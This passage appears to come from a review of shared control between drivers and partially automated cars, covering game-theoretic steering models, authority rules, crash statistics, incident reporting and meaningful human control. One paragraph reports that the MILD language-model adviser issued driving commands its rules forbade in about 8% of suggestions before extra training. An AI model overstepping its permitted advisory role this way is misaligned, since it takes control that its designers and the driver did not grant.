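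The survey can't show that cooperative steering caused the difference. IIHS did not assign people to cars at random, so the two groups of owners may have differed before they bought their cars. Each group also covered only two makes, so the makes' displays or reminders could explain the result. Hands-free driving is a less likely explanation, since each group had one make that allowed it and one that did not. The owners were also predicting their behaviour from a video, and may act differently on the road. Researchers could test this better by lending people the same car and randomly choosing whether its automation stays on when they steer.

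### Should cars share control or trade it?

Researchers disagree about whether shared steering is worthwhile. De Winter and colleagues published a debate on the question, based on ten years of classroom debates, in which Abbink defends haptic shared control, de Winter defends traded control and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

Carmakers still hold drivers responsible when the automation fails, so Abbink argues that drivers need to know what it is doing and be able to correct it at once. In Abbink's view, inattention, lost skills and misplaced trust come from trading control between driver and automation, rather than from automation itself. Traded control works in aircraft because pilots are trained, fly in pairs and usually have more time to act. A driver who keeps steering with the automation should be able to feel its limits and stay in practice. Abbink would accept traded control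 once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does.

De Winter replies that shared control preserves human error for the sake of small benefits. In one simulator study, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The extra speed adds about 15% to the energy of a crash, though weakening the guidance at high speed prevented the increase in the same study. De Winter adds that the guidance can be too weak to feel when the driver and the automation steer the same way, so drivers may not know whether the system is on.

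Both sides cite an experiment in which 42 people drove round bends. Haptic guidance reduced their largest sideways error by 11% compared with manual steering. Abbink stresses that the driver and light guidance together did better than either alone, while de Winter stresses that a stiffer automatic controller reduced the error by 35% with no driver involved. If the aim is only to stay in the lane, de Winter has the better argument. Abbink answers that the main purpose of haptic guidance is to help drivers catch failures, which this experiment did not test.

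De Winter estimates crash numbers from a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The automation either steered round a pedestrian or, to imitate a fault, steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that the automation works in 99% of emergencies and does the worst possible thing in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, fully automatic steering would lead to 10 crashes, strong haptic guidance to 55 and weak guidance to 228. Guidance leads to more crashes because a driver who shares control can still steer the wrong way or too late.

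These figures are a good argument for letting automation act alone in an emergency, if it is as reliable as de Winter assumes. They are much less relevant to an ordinary motorway trip. Emergency systems act for a moment, and Abbink notes that nobody stops watching the road because they expect emergency braking to save them. Lane centring runs for hours, and drivers do come to rely on it. De Winter accuses Abbink of excluding emergency systems from the debate because they are an inconvenient counterexample, but drivers do use the two kinds of system differently.

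Petermeijer finds gaps in both arguments. Shared control also annoys drivers when the automation is wrong, because they have to push against it. Drivers still preferred it to traded control with the same software in a test-track study where the automation guided the car too close to a parked one. There is also little evidence that keeping drivers' hands busy helps them pay attention to the road. The Volvo experiments described earlier add to this doubt, since participants who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not. But that car could steer without them, so they held the wheel without helping to steer.

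Petermeijer recommends choosing between traded and shared control according to how predictable the road is. Traded control suits simple roads where the automation can warn the driver well in advance or bring the car safely to a stop, while shared control suits places where the automation's limits are unclear and the driver may have to correct it quickly. In city traffic, where nobody can predict how much warning the driver will get, Petermeijer recommends either shared control or traded control with the driver's hands always near the wheel. Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro, the hands-on city system described earlier, is close to the second option.

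## How conflicts between the driver and the automation are settled

When the driver and the automation steer towards different places, the car's path may depend on the stiffness of a motor, the weight of each input in a blend, or a rule that switches the automation off. Engineers often choose these settings using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else does. They treat the driver and the automation as two players in a game, which can help predict how a driver will respond to a design before anyone builds it.

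### A game with a shared goal

This invented game has a single step. A car needs to move sideways within its lane, away from a wide lorry in the next one. The driver contributes a shift of *u*D metres, the automation contributes *u*A, and the car moves by the sum of the two:

*y* = *u*D + *u*A

Each player has a cost function, which counts both missing the target and making an effort:

*J*i = *q*i(*y* − *r*i)² + *u*i²

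Here *i* stands for either player, *r* is that player's target, and *q* is how much missing it matters compared with effort. For both players, *r* is 1 metre and *q* is 1.

Suppose each player chooses the input that minimises their own cost, taking the other's input as given. Each player's best input is then *u*i = *q*i(*r*i − *y*). Adding the two inputs gives *y* = 2(1 − *y*), so the car moves 0.67 metres. Each player contributes 0.33 metres and incurs a cost of 0.222. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can lower their cost by changing only their own input.

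Both players would do better if one person picked both inputs to minimise the total cost. Each player would then contribute 0.4 metres, the car would move 0.8 metres, and each player's cost would fall to 0.20. A shared goal does not by itself coordinate independent players. They do too little because each counts only their own benefit from every extra centimetre, although it benefits both.

The second result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other choice would lower one player's cost without raising the other's. It is also fragile, because if the automation contributes 0.4 metres, the driver can cut their own cost from 0.20 to 0.18 by easing off to 0.3. An engineer can program the software to keep contributing its share but can't ensure that the driver does the same.

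In a Stackelberg game, one player leads by committing to an input and the other follows with the best response. If the automation leads and its software accounts for the driver's response, its best choice is to contribute only 0.2 metres, because the driver will make up part of the shortfall.

| Arrangement | Driver's input | Automation's input | Shift | Driver's cost | Automation's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
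| Independent play (Nash) | 0.33 m | 0.33 m | 0.67 m | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Automation leads (Stackelberg) | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Joint optimisation (Pareto) | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The driver is worse off here because the software minimises only the automation's cost. If the software led but minimised the sum of both costs, it would contribute 0.43 metres and the driver would add only 0.29. The total cost would be slightly lower than in independent play.

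### A game with conflicting goals

Suppose the driver wants to move 1 metre to avoid a rubbish bag that the sensors have missed. The automation's target is to stay put (*r* = 0), and missing the target matters more than before (*q* = 4 for both). At the Nash equilibrium, the driver steers 2.22 metres one way, the automation steers 1.78 metres the other way, and the car moves 0.44 metres. Of the 4 metres of combined input, 89% cancels out.

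Joint optimisation removes this waste. Each player contributes 0.24 metres, the car moves 0.47 metres, and the total cost drops from 10.1 to 2.1. But the car still hits the bag if it needs the full metre to clear it. Minimising the total cost treats the two targets as equally good, even though the automation's target is based on a mistake.

If the driver's cost is weighted at 80% and the automation's at 20%, the car moves 0.77 metres. These weights cannot be derived mathematically, so someone has to settle the question of authority by deciding whose target to trust.

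### Steering as a continuous game

Real steering is a stream of small corrections, so engineers extend the game over time. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, uses a common form called a linear-quadratic differential game. Its state, *x*, lists errors such as the distance from the intended path. The state changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *B*D*u*D + *B*A*u*A

and each player's cost adds up over time:

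*J*i = ½ ∫ (*x*ᵀ*Q*i*x* + *u*Dᵀ*R*iD*u*D + *u*Aᵀ*R*iA*u*A) d*t*

The matrices *A* and *B* describe how the vehicle responds, and *Q* and *R* set the penalty on each error and each input. The system is linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect, and the penalties are quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples its penalty.

At the Nash equilibrium, each player steers in proportion to the errors, *x*, so that *u*i = −*K*i*x*. The gain, *K*i, is how strongly the player corrects an error. Each player's best gain depends on the other's, so an engineer has to find both gains together by solving a pair of coupled Riccati equations.

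In the simplest case, the only error is the distance from the lane centre, and each input adds directly to the car's sideways speed. A driver steering alone who weights error and effort equally has a best gain of 1. They initially correct a 1-metre error at 1 metre per second, and halve it in 0.69 seconds. When automation with the same costs joins in and the two act independently, each player's gain falls to 0.58 at the Nash equilibrium because, as in the one-step game, each eases off when the other is helping. The error then halves in 0.60 seconds. Joint optimisation keeps both gains at 1 and halves the error in 0.35 seconds.

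### Inferring the driver's costs

An engineer can choose the automation's cost function so that the equilibrium gives a good overall result. In the shared-goal game, raising the automation's *q* from 1 to 3 moves the car 0.8 metres, and the driver contributes only 0.2. But to choose that value, the engineer has to know the driver's costs, and must usually infer them from the driver's behaviour.

An engineer can use the equilibrium condition, *u*D = *q*D(*r*D − *y*), to estimate *q*D. If the driver's target is 1 metre and they contribute 0.2 metres to a shift of 0.8, *q*D must be 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1. A driver steering alone towards that target would contribute *q*D/(1 + *q*D) metres, so an engineer who ignored the automation would estimate *q*D at 0.25, a quarter of its true value.

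If the engineer does not know the target either, one observation is not enough, because a driver with a target of 1.2 metres and a *q* of 0.5 would contribute the same 0.2 metres.

Varga also describes a "chicken or the egg" problem. The automation's design depends on the person's cost function, but that function can change in response to the automation. For example, a driver whose car steers well may start to care less about small errors, so earlier measurements of their cost function would be out of date.

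Varga solves this by repeating the design while the system is running. The software estimates both players' gains from recent measurements, giving older ones steadily less weight. It then finds the cost functions that best explain those gains as a Nash equilibrium, and recalculates the automation's gain to serve an overall objective set by the designer.

Varga tested this on a simulated road-maintenance vehicle, in which the automation steers the vehicle and a person moves its hydraulic arm. Halfway through a two-minute run, the weight the simulated operator gave to the arm's position fell from 50 to 0.5, as it might if the operator were tired or working in fog. Automation that updated every second had less than a tenth of the tracking error of automation with fixed settings. A trial with a real person using a joystick also showed closer tracking, but Varga gives no statistics for it and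 plans a larger study.

The method assumes that people steer optimally for their own cost functions. In a partially automated car, the automation would also steer more when the driver cared less about steering. That would help a driver struggling in fog, but it could give a bored driver even less reason to pay attention.

### Do drivers play these games?

Varga cites 2009 research by Braun and colleagues in which the physical interactions between people settled into a Nash equilibrium. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, the Cambridge engineers Xiaoxiang Na and David Cole studied whether game theory can also describe how drivers respond to automated steering. They modelled a driver in a car that steers to avoid collisions, and they argue that good predictions of the driver's response would speed up development and make field tests cheaper.

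In *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, Na and Cole (2021) derived two driver models, one from a Nash equilibrium and one from a Stackelberg equilibrium. Na, Cole and Li (2022) then showed in simulation that two Nash-type models can differ if they make different assumptions about how drivers steer, and also ran an experiment in a fixed-base driving simulator. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model*, Na and Cole (2022) evaluated a Nash model by fitting its main parameters to data.

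Fitting a game model to steering data can show whether the model reproduces drivers' steering, but not whether drivers mentally work out an equilibrium. A driver who keeps turning the wheel until the car goes where they want might steer in much the same way. Drivers' objectives, as estimated in a stationary simulator, may also change on a real road, where the driver feels the car move and could be hurt.

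Real drivers also make mistakes and do not decide continuously. *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving* (Zhao and Zhu, 2024) models both. The assistance system leads by choosing the plan it predicts will benefit the driver most. The driver follows, deciding only at certain moments. The probability that the driver picks an option of value *V* is proportional to e^(*βV*), where *β* measures how reliably the driver picks the better option. If one of two options is worth 1 unit more, the driver picks it 73% of the time when *β* is 1 and 95% of the time when *β* is 3.

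Zhao and Zhu's software first learns a general model from many types of driver, then adapts it to an individual using a small amount of data. On a simulated three-lane road with obstacles, it helped simulated drivers reach their destination and saved time compared with driving unaided.

### When the automation cannot measure the goal

Many of these methods assume that the automation can measure every error that matters to either player. Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, dropped this assumption. In their version of the maintenance vehicle, the automation did not measure how far the arm was from where the operator wanted it, but estimated this from the operator's joystick input and its own steering. A car could use the driver's pull on the wheel in a similar way.

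To find suitable settings, they first designed a controller with full information in simulation. They then replaced the two-player game with a single cost function whose minimum gives nearly the same behaviour. For the earlier shared-goal game, minimising (*y* − 1)² + *u*D² + *u*A² gives exactly the same behaviour. This function counts the missed distance once, whereas joint optimisation counts it once for each player and so moves the car further.

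Sixteen people tried three controllers on a test bench without knowing which was which. The arm's average error was 50 centimetres when the automation ignored the arm, 33 with full information and 35 with limited information. The improvement from 50 to 35 was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Participants rated the help at 3.5, 7.8 and 7.0 out of 10 respectively.

Varga and colleagues also conclude that the full-information and limited-information controllers performed equally well, but their equivalence test does not establish this, because both p-values needed to be below 0.05 and they were 0.15 and 0.43. The averages are close, and a larger group might have settled the question. The simulated vehicle moved at walking pace and the two players controlled different parts of it, so two players turning the same steering wheel at motorway speed might behave quite differently.

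### Rules for shifting authority

An engineer can set the driver's authority with a rule instead of solving a game. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, explain that the driver's weight in a blend can be fixed or change during the trip, either by hand or automatically according to the driver's state. Other rules use the risk of a crash or the software's confidence in its own plan, though each can give authority to the wrong partner.

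| Authority depends on | The automation gains authority when | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The car is about to leave its lane or hit something | The driver is leaving the lane on purpose to avoid an obstacle |
| Driver's state | The driver seems distracted or drowsy | The monitoring system classes a driver looking at a phone as attentive |
| Software's confidence | The automation's possible paths closely agree | The software has missed an obstacle, so all the paths run into it |

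A 2019 steering controller by Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink, which Varga and colleagues cite, bases its authority on the time left before the car crosses the lane line. A car 0.9 metres from the line would cross it in 1.8 seconds if it drifted sideways at 0.5 metres per second, but in 0.6 seconds if the driver swerved at 1.5 metres per second. A rule that simply gave the automation more authority as time ran out would therefore resist the swerve more than the drift.

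Combining the rules could help. If the driver is looking ahead and steering firmly, the software could treat a swerve as evidence that the sensors have missed something, though the driver might still be swerving to avoid a shadow.

The speed of the change matters too. In the earlier blending example, where the driver holds the wheel at 20 degrees, a sudden rise in the driver's weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would make the car's steering jump from 6 to 14 degrees. A gradual change avoids the jolt but takes time that the driver may not have in an emergency.

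### Who should have the last word in an emergency?

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, argues that a car should sometimes take authority from its driver. A driver can fail to do something necessary, such as brake, or do something dangerous, such as pull into an occupied lane. A warning leaves the decision with the driver, who may have too little time to respond, be distracted, or dismiss the warning for a plausible but mistaken reason. In such cases, Inagaki would let the car brake or block the dangerous action without the driver's agreement.

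The driver can override what Inagaki calls soft protection, but not hard protection. Drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it may not stop every mistake.

There is a serious case for leaving final authority with the human. Inagaki quotes the Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". The principles of human-centred automation likewise require the human to be in command, because the human bears ultimate responsibility for safety. The software may also misunderstand the situation, and under hard protection a driver who recognises the mistake cannot override the software.

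Japanese regulators also worried that drivers would stop paying attention if they expected the car to save them. Partly for this reason, automatic emergency braking in Japan at the time was designed to reduce the damage from collisions, not to prevent them.

Inagaki answers this worry by distinguishing overtrust (wrongly judging a system to be trustworthy) from overreliance (acting on that judgement). Like Abbink, Inagaki doubts that drivers would stop watching the road because of emergency braking. Unlike relying on cruise control, relying on emergency braking would free almost no attention and leave no chance to step in if it failed.

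This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is weaker for a partially automated car. A driver who looks at a phone while lane centring is on gains several minutes of free attention, and may feel safe doing so partly because the car has emergency braking as a backup.

The case for machine authority is strongest when the driver is doing nothing. In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes there was no sign that either driver had braked or steered, so automatic braking would not have overruled any action by the driver. It is harder to decide whether a car should resist a driver who is doing something dangerous.

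### The 2026 crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a driver was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, in a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, Texas, with a 30 mph speed limit. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right, but it went straight on and hit a house at over 70 mph, killing someone inside.

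Fortune (2026) reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he said that he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest that he wanted the car to drive more assertively, but they cannot show why he pressed the pedal that evening. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it issued its preliminary report, although The Next Web states that the agency found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash.

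The override gave the driver the final authority that defenders of human control ask for, but pressure on a pedal doesn't reveal the driver's intention. A driver who wants to go faster can produce the same signal as one who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake or passed out with a foot on the pedal.

Hard protection could have limited the acceleration. A crash at 70 mph involves more than five times the energy of one at 30 mph. However, a strict limit might stop another driver from accelerating off a level crossing as a train approaches. One compromise would be to limit the power at first and give full control only if the driver released the pedal and pressed it again. An unconscious driver would be unlikely to do that, though someone who had confused the pedals might.

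### Language models as mediators

Two recent systems use language models to interpret the driver's behaviour in the light of the surrounding scene.

*SAFe-Copilot*, the framework described earlier for merging human and automated plans, first converts numbers into verbal labels, such as "light" or "strong" for braking and "stop" or "drive forward" for a planned path. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, receives these labels with three camera images covering one second. It then chooses one of the two plans or combines them. In one example, the driver crosses a solid yellow line to avoid an open car door while traffic approaches. The model treats this as a temporary manoeuvre, with the car returning to its lane once it is safe.

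The framework can also request help from the driver when the automation seems uncertain. It measures how much the automation's possible paths differ from one another and how much their average changes between camera frames. If the automation is consistently wrong, both measures can be low, in which case the driver gets no request.

The researchers tested the choice between plans in 40 simulated scenarios, with human plans written in advance. When half of the human plans were correct, the software accepted all of the correct ones, and 88% of the plans it accepted were correct. When a quarter were meant to be correct, 80% of the plans it accepted were correct. The accuracy reported for this second condition is not quite consistent with that intended share, since it implies that about 40% of the human plans were correct.

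In a survey, 38 people looked at the same scenes, and 92% of their answers agreed with the software's choice. The 92% seems to include the 6.6% of answers in which people had a better plan but found the software's plan acceptable.

In a further test on 180 simulated scenarios, the framework requested human input when the automation was uncertain. Compared with the same automation without human help, the collision rate fell from 46.1% to 38.9%, and route completion rose from 65.5% to 74.2%. This comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the language model and how much from the human input.

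*MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model much less authority. The system is for Level 2 cars and only offers advice. One model monitors the driver and the road, while a second suggests warnings, a driving mode, a following gap, or changes to the cabin's temperature and lighting. The second model also receives relevant traffic laws, the car's limits and the driver's preferences. In one test case, a driver who normally preferred assertive driving was anxiously parking in heavy traffic. MILD advised the driver to watch the surrounding gaps, putting safety ahead of the usual preference.

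Keeping the language model in this advisory role took extra training. In tests on recordings of both drivers and roads, about 8% of one version's usable suggestions included driving commands, which the rules did not allow. A further stage of training cut this to 0.35%.

Twenty drivers also rated the adequacy of the suggestions. In scenes where only the driver's state was a concern, the full system scored 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.9 without information about the driver. When the concern was on the road, removing information about the road cut the score from 4.6 to 2.2. A mediator therefore seems to need information about both the driver and the road.

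The tests used recordings, so nobody had to act on MILD's advice. For an angry, distracted driver reversing in the rain, it recommended a short pause, fresh air and cool white lighting. The pause is sensible, but the tests cannot show whether the lighting would calm anyone down. MILD is also too slow for emergencies. In one test, the slowest 5% of its responses took at least 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 48 metres. The car's other systems are responsible for avoiding collisions.

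These tests of SAFe-Copilot and MILD leave out how a driver would react to the mediator. A driver who turns left and feels the car do something else may turn harder, brake or let go, which a plan written in advance can't do. Simulated drivers could react, but only a comparison with real drivers would show whether their reactions are realistic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) raises this problem for automated cars that have to predict how human drivers will respond to them. Many researchers have tested such cars on simulated drivers that nobody had checked against natural driving. Others have used real people, but had them play something like a video game seen from above.

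## Whether supervised automation makes driving safer, and who answers for its failures

Supervised automation has shown no clear safety benefit so far in comparisons of real-world crashes between cars that have it and similar cars that don't. Simulators can show how a driver responds to a staged failure, but researchers need these crash comparisons to find out whether the automation makes driving safer overall.

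### Crash rates for BMWs and Nissans

In 2021, HLDI studied insurance claims for BMWs and Minis from model years 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. Some of these cars had partial automation, some had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, and some had neither. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce these claims further.

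BMWs with collision warnings and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, points out that the cars with cruise control also had better emergency braking, which may explain the larger reduction. On some models without cruise control, the braking worked only up to 35 mph. Adding lane centring, which completed the partial automation, made no further difference.

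Insurance claims include many bumps in car parks, which could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino, who works for IIHS, therefore used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle in front, and crashes in which it left its lane unintentionally. Cicchino divided the number of crashes by estimated miles driven, based on odometer readings, and adjusted the rates for state, model, and the driver's age and gender.

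The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance feature. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Cars and crash type | Motorway-type roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 26% lower (0% to 45% lower) | 43% lower (20% to 59% lower) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 25% lower (0% to 44% lower) | 31% lower (7% to 49% lower) |
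| BMW, lane departure | 11% lower (32% lower to 17% higher) | No significant difference |

The encouraging differences in crashes for the Rogue were at least as large on slow roads as on motorways. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's lane centring works only behind another vehicle, and drivers seldom use such systems on local streets. If the automation were preventing the crashes, the differences should be much smaller on slow roads.

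Better headlights may be part of the explanation. Rogues of that age came with poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. The difference in lane departures on motorways was largest in the dark, at 43%. But IIHS has found that better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so something else probably contributed. People who pay extra for ProPILOT may also drive differently.

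The 26% is also suspiciously large given how little people use these systems. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. At 20%, even a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on would reduce the total by only about a fifth. Owners of cars with General Motors' Super Cruise had it on for 40% of the miles where it was available. To produce a 26% reduction at that rate, the automation would have to prevent, while it was on, 65% of the rear-end crashes that emergency braking did not.

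The slow-road check has a weakness because the mileage estimates don't separate road types. If ProPILOT owners did a larger share of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove there less, and the study would understate any benefit on motorways. But slow roads would have to make up a 43% smaller share of their driving to explain the whole 43% difference, which seems unlikely.

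IIHS's president, David Harkey, says partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". His claim goes slightly beyond the data, because the Rogues with partial automation had only 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways, and the BMW interval is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. These were also early systems, which neither company still sells.

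### How many crashes partial automation could prevent

Even a very good motorway system could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Cicchino calculates that 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used the automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, including some that emergency braking would prevent anyway. Systems that also work on city streets could address more crashes, but they face more kinds of hazards there.

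Other studies of motorway systems have had mixed results. Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise and found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorway-type roads. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. That suggests smoother driving, but hard braking is an imperfect guide to crashes because a driver who fails to notice a stopped car doesn't brake at all.

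### Problems with carmakers' own figures

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with Autopilot on and for driving with only its crash-avoidance features on. Goodall (2024) adjusted these rates for the amount of motorway driving in each and found that they were closer than Tesla had reported.

Road type matters because motorways have no junctions and relatively few crashes. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had only 10% of the crashes. A system used only on interstates would therefore have 62% fewer crashes per mile than the national average even if it made no difference to safety.

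The national average also includes teenage drivers and old cars. A new car with partial automation usually has emergency braking as well, which accounts for much of any improvement. In Cicchino's study, Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with no front crash prevention, but Rogues with only warnings and emergency braking had 49% fewer.

Takeovers just before impact also make crashes hard to classify. Suppose the automation steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel a second before hitting it. A carmaker that counts only crashes in which the automation was on at impact would record this one as manual driving. Also counting crashes that happen soon after the automation turns off would capture it, but would include crashes that drivers cause by themselves after switching the automation off.

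A fair comparison would use similar drivers in the same car model on the same roads and record when the automation was on. Carmakers have much of this information, but outside researchers usually know only which features a car has.

### Why US incident reports cannot rank carmakers

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

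Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all the reports, with nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026. Ford submitted 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. These counts don't show how much more dangerous one company's automation is than another's, because the reports do not include the miles driven with automation on. Electrek believes that Tesla drivers cover more of those miles than any other company's customers.

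Companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Ford's connected cars send some data, but the NTSB found that the data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an inflated airbag. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16 of Ford's 35 reports. Only two reports listed data from the car as the source, and in one of those, according to its description, the driver had reported the crash. The source of another 11 is unknown.

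If two companies each have 1,000 reportable crashes, but one learns of 900 and the other of 50, the first will appear to have 18 times as many, although their cars are equally safe. The NTSB concludes that the federal data are probably not comprehensive.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Tesla's reported crashes reached a record 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). The rise could mean that the automation has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that drivers pay less attention. The reports are most useful for finding individual failures to investigate, but investigators need to know what happened.

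### Fatal crashes in Tesla's redacted filings

In nearly all of its public crash reports, Tesla redacts the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was on a road where the system was meant to operate. It says these details are confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

Electrek's reporters have been matching the remaining details to local news stories. They compare the place, time, vehicle and outcome, and check that no other crash that month fits. By mid-October they had identified nine fatal crashes that the public had not previously connected with Tesla's automation. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported that the investigation had found three more.

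For any of these crashes, an entry that the system was "engaged" does not establish whether the automation made an error, whether the driver had time to correct it, or whether the driver was overriding it, as in the Texas crash described earlier. Without the software version, outsiders may not even be able to tell whether the car was using Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving. When a Tesla hit a pickup while turning left at a junction in Batavia, Illinois, Electrek inferred from the manoeuvre that the Tesla was using Full Self-Driving.

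Two of the nine crashes show how much the missing description matters. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two 2020 Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. The filings verify that driver assistance was engaged and the cars were at 0 mph.

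The public can't tell from the filings whether the automation braked for an obstacle that was not there or stopped on purpose because the driver had fallen ill or asleep and did not respond to its alerts, as some Level 2 systems are designed to do. Engineers would have to fix a false detection in the first case and make the car stop somewhere safer in the second.

### Meaningful human control

People can disagree about who should answer for a crash even when they have a complete record of it. One approach to the question is meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep some control over automated systems and responsibility for what those systems do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* sets out two conditions for such control.

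The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. A driver's reasons for slowing down might include a stopped car, a child near the kerb or a passenger who feels sick. The tracing condition requires responsibility for the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person. That person should understand what the system can do, be able to influence the outcome and know that they are responsible.

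Suppose a car works perfectly for three months under a driver's supervision, then fails to slow down for a stationary vehicle. Tracking has failed from the driver's point of view, because avoiding the vehicle is an overwhelming reason to brake and the car does not respond to it. But if engineers programmed the car to ignore stationary objects at high speed so that it would not brake for bridges, it is responding to their reasons as they intended. Whether it satisfies the tracking condition depends on whose reasons should count.

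Legally, the failure traces to the driver, who agreed to watch the road. The link is weaker in the fuller sense of tracing, because it is hard to say that the driver had both the understanding and the ability it requires. After three months without a failure, the driver has learned little about what the system cannot do, and the manual may not mention this limit. The driver may also have only a second or two to act. In the Volvo test-track experiments described earlier, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it, mostly because they expected the car to respond.

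A driver who gets drunk or picks up a phone may also be unable to react in the last two seconds, but responsibility can be traced to their earlier choice, which they made with plenty of time and knowledge of the risk. The engineers had time and knowledge too, so responsibility for a crash can be traced to them as well as to the driver.

### A simulator study of perceived control

The same paper, published in May 2026, reports an experiment on whether drivers feel they have meaningful control. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and used a motorised steering wheel but no pedals. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way rural road, and participants had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles.

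Each participant drove once manually, then four times in the shared mode and four times in the traded mode described earlier, in random order. Every automated drive included a silent failure in which the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist. The researchers had warned participants that the automation might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene.

With shared control, participants responded sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations, p < 0.001), their minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer (by 0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.03), and their peak force was lower. The researchers defined the start of a response differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time but not the difference in time to collision.

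The researchers predicted 15 relationships between what participants did and how they felt, and confirmed only one. The more the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less participants felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001). This result remains statistically significant after correcting for the 15 tests.

The researchers also found, contrary to their expectations, that participants who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control (p = 0.014). They suggest that an early response needs only a small correction, which may feel like less of an achievement than a large, late one. If so, a driver's sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are supervising.

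The feeling of being understood was also misleading, because the automation followed a fixed path and had no model of the driver. A carmaker could therefore tune the steering to make drivers feel understood without making the car respond better to their reasons.

Feelings of responsibility varied with the design. One participant felt less responsible in the traded mode because they were physically disengaged from the wheel, and another in the shared mode when the motor forced the car into certain moves. Neither the number of interventions nor the distance from the automation's path predicted how responsible participants felt.

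The paper describes its findings as preliminary because the sample was small and the participants had similar backgrounds. Participants also encountered a failure about every 100 seconds, so the experiment cannot show how responsible people feel after months without one.

### Does accepting the role mean accepting the blame?

In *Driving with the Machine*, Story (2022) argues that a driver can be to blame for what the software does. Story, a philosopher, rode with a former student, Charlie, who called his Tesla's Full Self-Driving software "Ego" and described driving with it as a team effort. Members of a human team can deserve praise or blame for something a colleague did. Ego cannot be morally responsible for anything, but Charlie has chosen to take part in a risky activity with it, so he may be to blame for an outcome he did not fully control.

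In an example of what philosophers call moral luck, two drivers look at their phones for the same five seconds, but only one of their cars fails during that time. People will usually blame the driver whose car failed more, although both took the same risk.

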